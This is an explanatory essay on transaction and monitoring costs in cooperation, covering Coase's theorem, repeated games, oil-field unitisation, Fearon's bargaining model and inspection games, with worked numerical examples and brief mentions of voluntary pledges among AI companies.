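# Transaction and monitoring costs: when they decide whether cooperation succeeds

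## What transaction and monitoring costs are

Transaction costs are what people, firms and states spend on finding partners, bargaining, checking performance and enforcing agreements, beyond what they spend on the shared activity itself. Monitoring costs are the transaction costs of checking whether others keep the agreement. Economists first studied transaction costs to explain why firms exist. These costs also help explain why parties who would all gain from an agreement so often end up without one.

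Suppose two dye works on opposite shores of a lake both draw their water from it and empty their waste into it. Treating the waste would cost each owner $10,000 a year, and each plant that treats its waste saves each owner $7,000 a year on cleaning the water they take in. If both treat, each owner spends $10,000 and saves $14,000, a net gain of $4,000. But if one owner promises to treat and secretly doesn't, that owner still saves $7,000 from the neighbour's treatment, while the neighbour ends up $3,000 worse off than with no agreement.

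So each owner wants to check on the other. Rain and river inflow change the water from week to week, so neither can detect cheating by looking at the intake pipe. Someone has to take samples at the other's outfall day and night, which costs $5,000 a year. The agreement is worth only $4,000 a year to each owner, so they do not sign, and they lose the $8,000 a year surplus from cooperation (what the parties gain together compared with having no agreement). If a reliable meter had cost $500, the same two owners might have reached a deal without trusting each other any more than they do now.

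### Where the idea comes from

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if, as textbooks said, prices steer labour and materials to their best use. Inside a factory, a workman moves from one department to another because his employer orders him to. Coase answered that there is a "cost of using the price mechanism": people have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and a firm replaces many of those contracts with one. *Transaction Costs*, an encyclopedia entry, criticises that essay for leaving the notion imprecise and dates its proper elaboration to Coase's 1960 article on harms such as smoke and noise. *History of the Concept of Transaction Costs* finds the first use of the term itself in a paper that Jacob Marschak published in 1950.

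By 1960, Coase's list included inspection, along with finding a partner, negotiating and drawing up the contract. He thought these operations were often costly enough to prevent bargains that would otherwise go ahead. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, a collection that reprints both essays, endorsed a tidier grouping by the economist Carl Dahlman: search and information, bargaining and decision, policing and enforcement. It helps to separate policing from enforcement, because either can fail without the other. One owner on the lake may know that the other is dumping waste but be unable to stop him, or she may have a severe penalty ready but never learn that he is dumping. That gives four parts: search, bargaining, monitoring and enforcement. The dye works can see each other across the water, so their search costs are zero, and monitoring makes up nearly all of their transaction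 costs.

Coase concluded that parties will rearrange their affairs by contract only when the gain exceeds the cost of arranging it. When it does not, there are three alternatives. One owner could buy the other's plant, which would remove the need to police a neighbour, although running a larger firm has its own costs. A government could order both to treat their waste and send inspectors, but this also costs money and may produce a rule that suits neither plant. Or everyone could leave the lake dirty, which Coase thought would commonly be the sensible choice. Rival states can seldom use the first two options, because they do not merge and no government has authority over them.

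Later economists took the idea in two directions. In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North places Oliver Williamson's books of 1975 and 1985 in a literature that treats market exchange, franchising and the merging of suppliers with their customers as efficient answers to such costs. North objects that most of economic history is a record of economies that never produced rules good enough for sustained growth. In the bazaar economies of North Africa and the Middle East, on his account, nobody publishes prices, and weights and measures are only partly standardised. Traders there profit by knowing more than the other party, so each tries to raise the other's transaction costs, and high costs can persist because somebody benefits from them.

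North and John Wallis estimated that the share of American national product devoted to transacting grew from 25 percent in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970. The figure covers only costs that pass through the market, such as banking and insurance, and it cannot include bargains that nobody made because they would have cost too much. North attributes the growth to specialisation, which brought far more dealings between strangers. The growth does not show that cooperation became harder, because a society can spend more on transacting in total while each exchange gets cheaper.

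### Two games, and what repetition changes

The dye works are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and that Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The table gives the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. It also gives the payoffs of a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it is confident enough that the other will. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

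| One side | The other side | Payoff to the first side: prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the first side: trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheats | cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| cheats | cheats | 1 | 3 |
| cooperates | cheats | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by cheating whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. Two players who reason this way both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the trust dilemma, nobody gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, since a shared stag (4) is better than a hare (3). But a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so with these numbers he should go for it only if he thinks the chance that his partner will too is above three in four.

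In a trust dilemma, a check only needs to raise confidence past that threshold, which it can do even if nobody can punish cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat even when it is certain the other is cooperating, so a check helps only if getting caught has unpleasant consequences.

In a *repeated game*, the parties play the same game again and again, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier conduct. How much these rewards and punishments matter depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next period counts compared with this one. At 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now. The discount factor can also represent the chance that there will be a next round.

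The harshest response to cheating is to cooperate until the other side cheats once, then never again. John Nash had already described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the experiment. If the discount factor is *d*, cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so even a purely selfish player has no reason to cheat if they give the next round at least half the weight of the current one.

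The general result is the *folk theorem*. In outline, self-interested players in a long-term relationship can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome (Kandori 2006, *Repeated Games*). James Friedman proved a version in 1971 that covers every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than some equilibrium of the single game would (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games*). (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone.) The players must be patient enough, meaning that their discount factors are close enough to 1.

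The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Both sides cheating in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many mixtures of cheating and cooperation. If the players know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, because no penalty can follow. Knowing this, they have nothing to protect in the round before, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The calculation above also assumed that each side sees what the other did immediately, accurately and at no cost.

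### When there is no court

A court changes the payoffs directly by fining cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than 2 points makes keeping the agreement the better choice whatever the other side does. The parties still have to produce evidence, but the penalty does not depend on their continuing to deal with each other.

States have no such court for most of what they promise one another, and a price-fixing cartel can hardly sue a member for undercutting the agreed price. These agreements have to be self-enforcing, which means that at every stage each party must find that it gains more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, given how the others will respond. The others usually respond by ceasing to cooperate, but they can respond only to violations they notice, so even a severe penalty is useless if nobody sees the violation. A weak penalty might be enough if detection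 were quick and certain. This logic fits North's summary, in which cooperation is worthwhile when play is repeated, the players know each other's past performance and there are few of them. It is hard to sustain when there is an endgame, information is lacking or there are many players.

North thought that villages needed few resources to meet the favourable conditions, because neighbours know one another's business anyway. As trade spread beyond the village, people had to put more resources into measurement and enforcement. Where no state enforced contracts, they relied on religious precepts, which worked only to the extent that people felt bound by them.

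### Four kinds of monitoring cost

The $5,000 for sampling belongs to the most visible kind of monitoring cost, the resources spent, including wages, instruments, travel and the time of whoever reads the results. This kind is often the easiest to reduce, since instruments get cheaper and the parties can share an inspector.

*Disclosure cost* is the harm a party suffers because a check reveals more about it than whether it complies. An inspector at the outfall may be able to work out the recipe for a profitable dye from what is in the water. The owner may then refuse the check, even though he intends to treat all the wastewater and the neighbour offers to pay for the check in full. Disclosure cost matters for *verification*, which is monitoring that gives one party evidence of another's compliance that it need not take on trust. Better evidence often requires closer access, which reveals more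 about the party being checked.

An error can be a missed violation, which lets a cheat carry on, or a false alarm, which punishes someone who kept the agreement. False alarms can do lasting damage where punishment is mutual. Under Tit for Tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose one of two such players wrongly believes, once, that the other has cheated. She cheats in reply, he copies her in the next round, she copies him in the one after, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, although neither meant to break the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists errors of perception and execution among the conditions under which the strategy has serious drawbacks.

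The last kind is delay before anyone finds a violation. In the repeated game above, a cheat earned 5 for one round before the punishment began. If the other side takes two rounds to find out, he earns 5 twice, and the minimum discount factor needed to keep him honest rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Delay is worse when the first few months of cheating can bring an advantage that later punishment can't undo.

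The four kinds of cost trade off against one another. Sampling the outfall hourly shortens the delay and reduces errors, but it costs more money and reveals more about the dye to the inspector. Monitoring must therefore be strong enough to make secret cheating unprofitable (the deterrence condition) and its costs low enough that each party still gains from the agreement (the participation condition).

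### The claim and its rivals

This leads to the strong claim that transaction and monitoring costs, more than goodwill or the size of the gain, decide whether cooperation holds. North came close to making this claim when he called transaction costs "a critical determinant of economic performance". If the claim is right, agreements should fail where checking compliance takes a lot of money or effort, even when the gains are large, and making checks easier should rescue them even if the parties' motives stay the same. The claim matters most where the parties have no court to turn to, as with states, or with AI companies that make voluntary pledges to each other.

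According to the Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it, rational parties who face no transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome however the law first distributes their rights. If we therefore attribute every failure among rational parties to transaction costs, without identifying those costs, then nothing could contradict the claim that they decide whether cooperation succeeds, and the claim would explain nothing. To test it, we have to identify the costs separately from the failure, as with the price of the sampling on the lake, and then see whether outcomes change when the costs do.

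One rival explanation is weak punishment, where everyone knows who is cheating but nothing happens to him. Laboratory evidence gives this some weight. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that when players pay into a common pot, cooperation typically starts well and collapses within several rounds. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2002 that cooperation became stable once players could pay to punish individual free-riders. The experimenters told the punishers at no cost who had contributed what, which suggests that cooperation had failed more for lack of a penalty than for lack of monitoring. After the costs of punishment, the net gain was low, and punishment paid off only over many rounds.

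The parties may also disagree about how to divide the gains. Both owners might accept that a clean lake is worth $8,000 a year but fail to reach a deal because the owner of the larger works demands three quarters of that sum. Part of this problem is a bargaining cost, since haggling takes time and lawyers. But if they would still be deadlocked when bargaining was free and both knew all the facts, cheaper monitoring will not help them.

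New entrants can undo an agreement even when all its members keep it. Suppose a third dye works opens on the lake. It has made no promise to the first two, and it benefits from the cleaner water while adding its own waste. Perfect monitoring would measure the first two works' losses but not prevent them.

The remaining explanation is lack of will, where a party does not want what the agreement would bring, or wants something else more. North allowed for this in his 1990 book, *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, which lists the players' motivation alongside the complexity of their environment and their ability to measure and enforce. This rival explanation is the hardest to tell apart from the claim, because a party with no intention of cooperating has every reason to complain about the price of inspection. An owner who never meant to treat his waste will object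 that sampling is too expensive at $5,000, and he will probably object to the $500 meter as well.

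## The cost of reaching an agreement

Many attempts to cooperate fail before monitoring matters, because the parties never agree on terms. The Coase theorem describes the opposite case, in which reaching an agreement costs nothing. Suppose a carpenter's saw disturbs the music teacher next door. The noise costs her 250 a month in lost lessons, and he could prevent it by spending 150 a month on a quieter workshop, for a net gain of 100. If the law allows the noise, she can pay him between 150 and 250 a month to stop it, and both gain. If the law gives her a right to quiet, he will spend the 150, because she would want at least 250 to accept the noise. He makes the workshop quieter in both cases, and the law affects only which of them pays for it.

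Now suppose bargaining costs 20 in lawyers' fees and lost time. The neighbours still have 80 to share, so the deal goes through as long as each gains more from it than they spend on bargaining. If bargaining costs 120, a deal would leave them 20 worse off in total, so they don't make one. Whether the noise continues then depends on whether the law allows it.

Coase's example was a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. In Econlib's version, in *Ronald H. Coase*, one more steer is worth $2 to the rancher and does $3 of damage. Even if the law does not make him pay for the damage, he does not raise the steer, because the farmer will pay him more than $2 not to. But if bargaining costs too much, he raises it and the farmer loses the $3.

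### Numbers, secrets and holdouts

Two neighbours need only one conversation, while a group of ten contains 45 pairs, any of which may have something to settle. Getting everyone's consent is harder still. If each person independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a draft, two people will both accept it 90 percent of the time, twenty will all accept it 36 percent of the time, and fifty only 8 percent of the time.

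Private information can stop a deal even when talking is free. Suppose the carpenter thinks it equally likely that quiet is worth 250 or 170 to the teacher. Both figures exceed his cost of 150, so they should always make a deal. If he asks for 170, he gains 20 for certain. If he asks for 249, he gains 99 half the time, or 49.5 on average, so he asks for 249 and loses the deal whenever her true figure is 170. She can tell him it is 170, but she would say the same if it were 250. He could lower his price after a refusal, but if she expects that, she has a reason to refuse at first even if her figure is 250.

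A *holdout* is a party who withholds consent that the others need, hoping for better terms. Suppose a canal must cross ten plots and is worth 100 more than the land it would use. Nine owners accept 5 each above the value of their land. The tenth knows that the canal is worthless without his plot, so he can ask for up to 55 above the value of his. The other nine could have worked this out too, so each would have preferred to sign last.

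### Bargaining in the laboratory

Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, listed the conditions they found implicit in Coase's argument, including two parties to each bargain, perfect knowledge of one another's payoffs, and no transaction costs. The last condition in FindLaw's longer quotation of the list is that people will strike mutually advantageous bargains when there are no transaction costs. This nearly assumes the conclusion, so it was worth testing whether people actually strike such bargains.

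In their experiments, two or three people who knew one another's payoffs bargained over an outcome. One of them, the "controller", had the right to choose the outcome alone, as the carpenter does when the law allows his noise. The others could try to persuade the controller to choose differently. The groups reached the outcome with the largest total payoff, as the theorem predicts.

Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee objected in 1985 that this confirmed only half of the theorem. A controller who can take $12 alone should insist on at least $12 of a joint $14, yet some of Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers settled for less than they could have taken alone. Their restraint may have made agreement easier than it would be between hard bargainers, so the result is weaker evidence about firms or rival states than it first appears. The groups were also small and nobody had secrets, so the experiments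 lacked both of the obstacles that prevented the carpenter's deal. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* reports a later experiment that restored some of the difficulty by modelling the bargaining on shared oil fields. Imperfect information affected how the players divided the gains and undermined their contracts.

### Oil fields that nobody could unite

The oil fields are a better test, because the firms were real and the stakes were high. Oil migrates underground, and under the American rule of capture it belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Each firm above a reservoir therefore drills quickly to extract the oil before its neighbours do. But fast extraction lowers the natural pressure that pushes the oil up. On the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1952. As pressure falls, gas comes out of solution, the remaining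 oil thickens, and much of it stays in the ground permanently.

The remedy is *unitisation*, in which the firms hand the whole field to one operator and divide the net revenue by a fixed formula. The trade paper *Oil Weekly* estimated in the 1940s that in fields where gas is dissolved in the oil, early unitisation would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained pumping. Unitisation also reduces the number of wells needed. Firms on the Slaughter field in west Texas never agreed on a single unit and ended up with 28 separate ones. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between them, they sank 427 water-injection wells that production did not require, at a total cost of about $156 million.

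*Oil field unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap, 1985) finds that firms turned down gains of this size mainly because they had unequal information about what each lease was worth. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compares three states with different rules. It also examines company records on seven Texas fields, none of which had a unit covering the whole field.

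| | Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When firms could form a unit | During exploration | After developing the field | After developing the field |
| Consent required | Majority | 63% of operators, by acreage (85% before 1951) | Everyone |
| Share of oil output from fieldwide units, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| The same, 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| The same, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

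The formula was hard to agree on partly because it was permanent. Once a single operator closes some wells and injects water through others, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, so the firms cannot correct the shares later. They had to value each lease in advance from a few boreholes and from company records that outsiders had little reason to trust. On the Prentice field in west Texas, engineers' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Side payments did not solve the problem, because every firm had a reason to claim its private data were favourable.

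Small firms held out more than large ones because each firm bears the loss from delay in proportion to its share of the field. Suppose a field is worth 100 if the firms unite now and 90 if they unite in two years. A firm entitled to 5 percent that raises its share to 7 percent by waiting gets 6.3 instead of 5. A firm entitled to 50 percent that raises its share to 52 percent gets 46.8 instead of 50.

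On federal land, firms usually united within about six months, before anyone had found oil. They divided the proceeds by acreage, since nobody yet knew whose acres were the good ones. Federal land may differ from private land in many other ways, but Libecap and Wiggins found that on older federal fields, which firms had developed before trying to unite, negotiations dragged on and often broke down as they did in Texas, although the same legal incentives to unite applied. Wyoming's Salt Creek field, discovered in 1917, had no unit until 1939. So much of the difference between federal and private land came from when the firms negotiated and what they knew by then.

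Voting rules mattered too. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 had formed units with less than full approval. Under the Texas rule, a single refusal could have kept any of those units from covering its whole field. After adjusting for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that the unitised share in 1975 was about 14 percentage points higher in Oklahoma than in Texas, and about 59 points higher in Wyoming than in Texas. The zero for Texas in 1948 is a special case, because the state's antitrust law effectively made unitisation illegal until 1949. AI companies that consider joint limits also have to take antitrust law into account.

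Fear of cheating had little to do with these failures. Once the firms form a unit, one operator runs the wells and pays out the revenue, so the others have no pumps they could use to break the agreement, and courts can enforce the contract. Agreements failed even though monitoring was a minor expense, so the case supports the broad claim that transaction costs decide whether cooperation succeeds, but counts against the narrower claim that monitoring costs do.

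However, some owners had good reason to refuse an agreement whatever they knew about the rocks. Oklahoma and Texas limited output with quotas in the 1930s, and Libecap and Wiggins (1984) show in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* that officials designed the quotas to favour small firms. Small leaseholders in Texas also routinely won exemptions from limits on well density. In Kilgore, a one-acre lot had 27 producing wells. A formula based on acreage would have removed this advantage, so small firms opposed compulsory unitisation in the Texas legislature, where bills for it failed for 26 years. Politics may not explain the whole difference between the states, and *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* attributes part of it to how people held the land.

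The gains may also have been smaller than the engineers thought. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) shows that where a field holds both oil and gas, a unit may not leave every owner better off. *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* (Mohan and Goorha, 2011) argues that unit contracts leave so much unspecified that joining one can destroy value. Both points probably explain some refusals, but they do not easily explain why firms signed readily before drilling but were reluctant to afterwards.

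*How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* (2018) found that 309 of California's 445 groundwater basins allowed unconstrained pumping, and offers the cost of assigning water rights as an explanation. *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities* (Libecap 2013) lists four things that raise the transaction costs of agreements between countries on matters such as the ozone layer and ocean fish stocks: scientific uncertainty, differing preferences, unequal information, and problems of compliance and new entry, the only one of the four that involves monitoring.

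### Why a long future can delay a deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have to bargain their way to an agreement before they can enforce it. This is so even though monitoring might matter more to states than it did to oil firms, since states have no court to hold them to a contract. Earlier scholars had sorted international problems into those where states need to coordinate on one of several arrangements and those where they need to prevent cheating. Fearon thinks nearly every problem involves both. Every side would usually prefer any of several possible treaties to none, but the sides disagree about which is best.

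In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. They hold out, losing something every year, until one of them gives in. After that they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which any cheating that comes to light ends cooperation for good. A cheat profits only during the *detection lag*, the time before the other side notices and responds. Suppose a state gets *z* a year from the deal, would get *a* a year while cheating undetected, and would lose *c* a year if cooperation collapsed. It will keep the agreement if

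*r* × (detection lag) ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and *r* is the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future, so a patient state has a low *r*. Take *a* = 5, *c* = 1 and *r* = 10 percent. A deal that gives each state 0.5 a year holds if the detection lag is at most 2.9 years. If one state gets 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second has less to lose by cheating, and the deal holds only if the lag is at most 2.2 years. Greater patience lets both deals survive longer lags, as the folk theorem would lead one to expect.

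But patience also raises the stakes of the bargaining. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. With one, the state that gets its preferred deal gains 1 a year and the other gains nothing. Getting the better deal forever is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10 percent, and 20 if the states are more patient and the rate is 5 percent. A patient state also loses less by waiting a year to concede. Both states therefore hold out longer. In the slowest equilibrium of Fearon's model, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year when the rate is 10 percent. By the same formula, the chance drops to 39 percent at a rate of 5 percent and to 18 percent at 2 percent.

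Better monitoring can also delay agreement. With a detection lag of two and a half years, only the even deal in the earlier example is enforceable, so the states have nothing to argue about and can sign it at once. If new instruments cut the lag to two years, the lopsided deal becomes enforceable too, and the state that would benefit from it has a reason to hold out. By Fearon's formula, the resulting standoff would last about 1.1 years on average.

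These results depend on only two deals being possible. When negotiators can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs, standard models predict immediate agreement however patient they are. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can hold out to show that it can manage without one. But theorists have also found cases in which delay disappears as the parties lose less by waiting, the opposite of Fearon's result, so a long future does not necessarily delay agreement. The problem can also recur after signing, when circumstances change and one party wants new terms, as in cartels that fail to renegotiate.

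In the historical record, bargaining seems to be the main obstacle to cooperation. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little sign that fear of broken promises hampered the economic policy talks at the 1978 Bonn summit. Fearon warns that this kind of evidence is biased. Governments that expect an agreement to be impossible to monitor have no reason to negotiate seriously, so they avoid talks or sign something vague. Researchers who study serious negotiations therefore see mostly cases where monitoring already seemed manageable. They will find disputes over terms even if poor monitoring prevented far more agreements than those disputes did. To reduce the bias, Fearon proposes following a whole issue, such as arms control, over many years, including years without negotiations.

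## How much monitoring deters cheating, and when it costs too much

Fearon suspects that governments avoid negotiating agreements they expect to be impossible to monitor. If he is right, it matters how good monitoring has to be and how much the parties can afford to spend on it. We can calculate this using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (5 for cheating a cooperating partner, 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for cheating) and a discount factor of 0.9.

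Now suppose each player pays *c* per round for monitoring, which detects cheating with probability *p* each round. Like the owners on the lake, the players have no other way to find out about cheating. Once cheating is detected, both players cheat in every later round and stop paying for monitoring. The calculation assumes that both pay for monitoring every round until then, although a player who trusts the other may prefer to skip it.

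### The two conditions

Cooperating forever is worth (3 − *c*)/(1 − 0.9), or 30 − 10*c*. Cheating each other forever is worth 10. A player who cheats once gets 5 − *c* now. With probability *p* the other finds out, and the future is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Otherwise cooperation continues, and the future is worth 0.9 × (30 − 10*c*) = 27 − 9*c*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

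30 − 10*c* ≥ 5 − *c* + 9*p* + (1 − *p*)(27 − 9*c*)

which simplifies to

*p*(18 − 9*c*) ≥ 2.

This is the deterrence condition. The 2 on the right is the immediate gain from cheating (5 instead of 3), and 18 − 9*c* is what the cheat loses if the other player finds out. If cheating for one round brings no net gain, neither does cheating for longer, because a cheat who goes undetected faces the same choice again in the next round.

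The participation condition requires monitoring to cost each player less than 2 a round, because each gets 3 − *c* with the agreement and 1 without it.

The deterrence condition is the stricter limit on costs. Every unit spent on monitoring makes cooperation less valuable, so a cheat has less to lose when cooperation ends.

| Monitoring cost per player per round | What a cheat loses if the other finds out | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating |
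|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 44% |
| 1.78 | 2 | 100% |

If monitoring costs more than 1.78, the agreement fails even when cheating is certain to be detected, although both players would still gain a little if it held.

Better monitoring usually costs more. Suppose the cost is proportional to the detection probability, so that *c* = *kp*, where *k* is the price of certain detection. The deterrence condition becomes 18*p* − 9*kp*² ≥ 2. The left side is largest when *p* = 1/*k*, where it equals 9/*k*, so cooperation is possible only if *k* is at most 4.5. At that limit, *p* is about 0.22 and *c* is 1, so cooperation starts to fail when monitoring costs only half of the gain of 2.

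With *k* = 5, for example, the players do best to buy a detection probability of 20 percent at a cost of 1 each. Cheating then brings in 2 and risks an expected loss of only 1.8, so each player does better by cheating and the agreement collapses. If both kept it, each would net 2 a round, twice what they get without it.

Players can also monitor too much. With *k* = 4, any detection probability between one in six and one in three deters cheating. Above one in three, the extra checks use up so much of the surplus that players again do better by cheating.

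The same steps give a general limit,

*k* ≤ δ*G*² / [4(1 − δ)*T*]

where δ is the discount factor, *G* is each player's surplus per round before monitoring costs, and *T* is the immediate gain from cheating. In the example, *G* and *T* are both 2. At the limit, monitoring always costs half the surplus, as long as the best detection probability comes out below 1. If the surplus doubles and the temptation stays the same, the players can afford to pay four times as much for certain detection. This complicates the strong claim that monitoring costs matter more than the size of the gain, because in this model a cost is prohibitive only relative to the gain.

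### When the evidence is noisy

The example assumed that monitoring never accuses an honest player. Real evidence often points only slightly one way or the other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit on cooperation that applies to any repeated game with noisy signals of this kind:

gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs]

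The gain is what a player would get from cheating in a single round, averaged over the whole course of play. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the odds of each signal. The variance of payoffs matters because rewards and punishments work by raising and lowering a player's payoff. If the right side is smaller than the gain from cheating, no system of rewards and punishments can deter cheating.

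One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Suppose the signal about each player's move is right 51 percent of the time. The detectability of cheating is then 0.02²/(0.51 × 0.49), or about 0.0016. At a discount factor of 0.9, the inequality implies that both players can cooperate in fewer than 4 percent of rounds, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. At a discount factor of 0.999, that limit rises to about 80 percent. Patience can therefore make up for poor evidence, but in this example the players must be very patient.

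Pooling the evidence cannot raise this ceiling, because Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it for a neutral mediator who already sees every signal and privately advises each player. Checking more often may not help either. If evidence accumulates at a steady rate, a shorter round contains less of it, and the discount between rounds shrinks in about the same proportion. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse for cases where everyone sees the same signals. Under some further conditions, cooperation is possible when detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ.

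### When an inspector decides whether to look

In these repeated games the detection probability is fixed in advance, but an inspector usually decides whether each visit is worth the effort. Game theorists began studying this decision in the 1960s, for arms control. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, think the first genuine inspection game in the open literature was probably one that Melvin Dresher published in 1962. He suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests.

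In the simplest version, the parties play once. The inspectee gains *g* if he cheats unseen and loses *f* if the inspector catches him. An inspection costs the inspector *i*, and she loses *d* if he cheats unseen. An inspection always finds cheating and prevents the damage. The table uses *g* = 10, *f* = 40, *i* = 1 and *d* = 20.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, inspectee 0 | Inspector −1, inspectee −40 |
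| Inspector does not inspect | Inspector 0, inspectee 0 | Inspector −20, inspectee 10 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If he always complies, she saves money by staying at home, but then he cheats and she wants to inspect. In equilibrium, each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between their two options. He is indifferent when she inspects with probability *g*/(*g* + *f*), or 20 percent, and she is indifferent when he cheats with probability *i*/*d*, or 5 percent.

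His cheating rate does not depend on the penalty, *f*. If *f* doubled to 80 and she kept inspecting at the old rate, he would stop cheating. She would then have no reason to inspect so often, so her rate would fall to 11 percent, where cheating breaks even for him again. He would still cheat 5 percent of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, would cut cheating to 2.5 percent. A heavier penalty therefore lets her inspect less, but he cheats less only if inspections cost less or cheating does more damage. In this game, at least, the cost of monitoring matters in the way the strong claim says.

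The result changes if the inspector profits from catching people. Avenhaus (2004) models ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the transport authority keeps the fines, in *Applications of Inspection Games*. In equilibrium, the share of passengers the authority checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare is 3, the fine 60 and a check costs 1.5, the authority checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both rates, because it doubles both what a passenger loses when caught and what the authority gains.

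The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that Munich's inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. The same problem could affect the other examples, because a detection probability calculated for the average person may be much too high for a practised cheat.

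### Committing to inspect

The inspector in the simple game does badly because the inspectee knows that she would stop inspecting if he always complied. She can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose she chooses 21 percent and uses a random device that he can check to decide when to inspect. His expected payoff from cheating is then 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5, so he complies. Her inspections cost an average of 0.21 a period, whereas inspections and undetected cheating cost her an average of 1 a period without the commitment.

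Michael Maschler worked out this idea in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) proves it generally for games of this kind. The inspector commits to the ordinary equilibrium rate, and the inspectee complies, even though he is indifferent at that rate. If she doubts that he will, she can set the rate slightly higher, as with the 21 percent. Commitment also makes a heavy penalty more useful to her. With *f* = 80, she can get full compliance by committing to a rate just above 11 percent.

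A commitment to keep inspecting is hard to maintain. Once everyone complies, inspectors find nothing, and anyone reviewing the budget will ask what the visits are for. It therefore helps to remove the inspector's discretion over whether to visit, for instance with a public random draw or a treaty that fixes how often visits happen.

A fixed stock of visits works less well. In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the inspectee can count them. He cheats at most once, and loses as much if caught as he gains if he succeeds. With two periods and one visit, the inspector in equilibrium uses her visit in the first period only a third of the time, because he can cheat safely afterwards. With ten periods, von Stengel's formula gives him an average payoff of 82 percent of the prize if there is one visit, 48 percent if there are three and 20 percent if there are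 five. Most of the cheating disappears if she can commit to a probability of visiting in each period, because he then complies while she has visits left and cheats only if they run out early.

In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) consider it natural for the theory to include an inspector who announces her strategy. Officials have been less comfortable with the theory's other assumption, that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that no one can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

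### Can heavy penalties replace detection?

If the inspector can commit to an inspection rate, a penalty of 990 allows her to inspect just over 1 percent of the time, and a penalty of 9,990 just over 0.1 percent. Becker (1968) made a similar argument about crime. If offenders respond only to the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment, the state can cut the probability almost to zero and raise the punishment to compensate. Crime stays the same, and the state saves money on police and courts. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but convicted few offenders.

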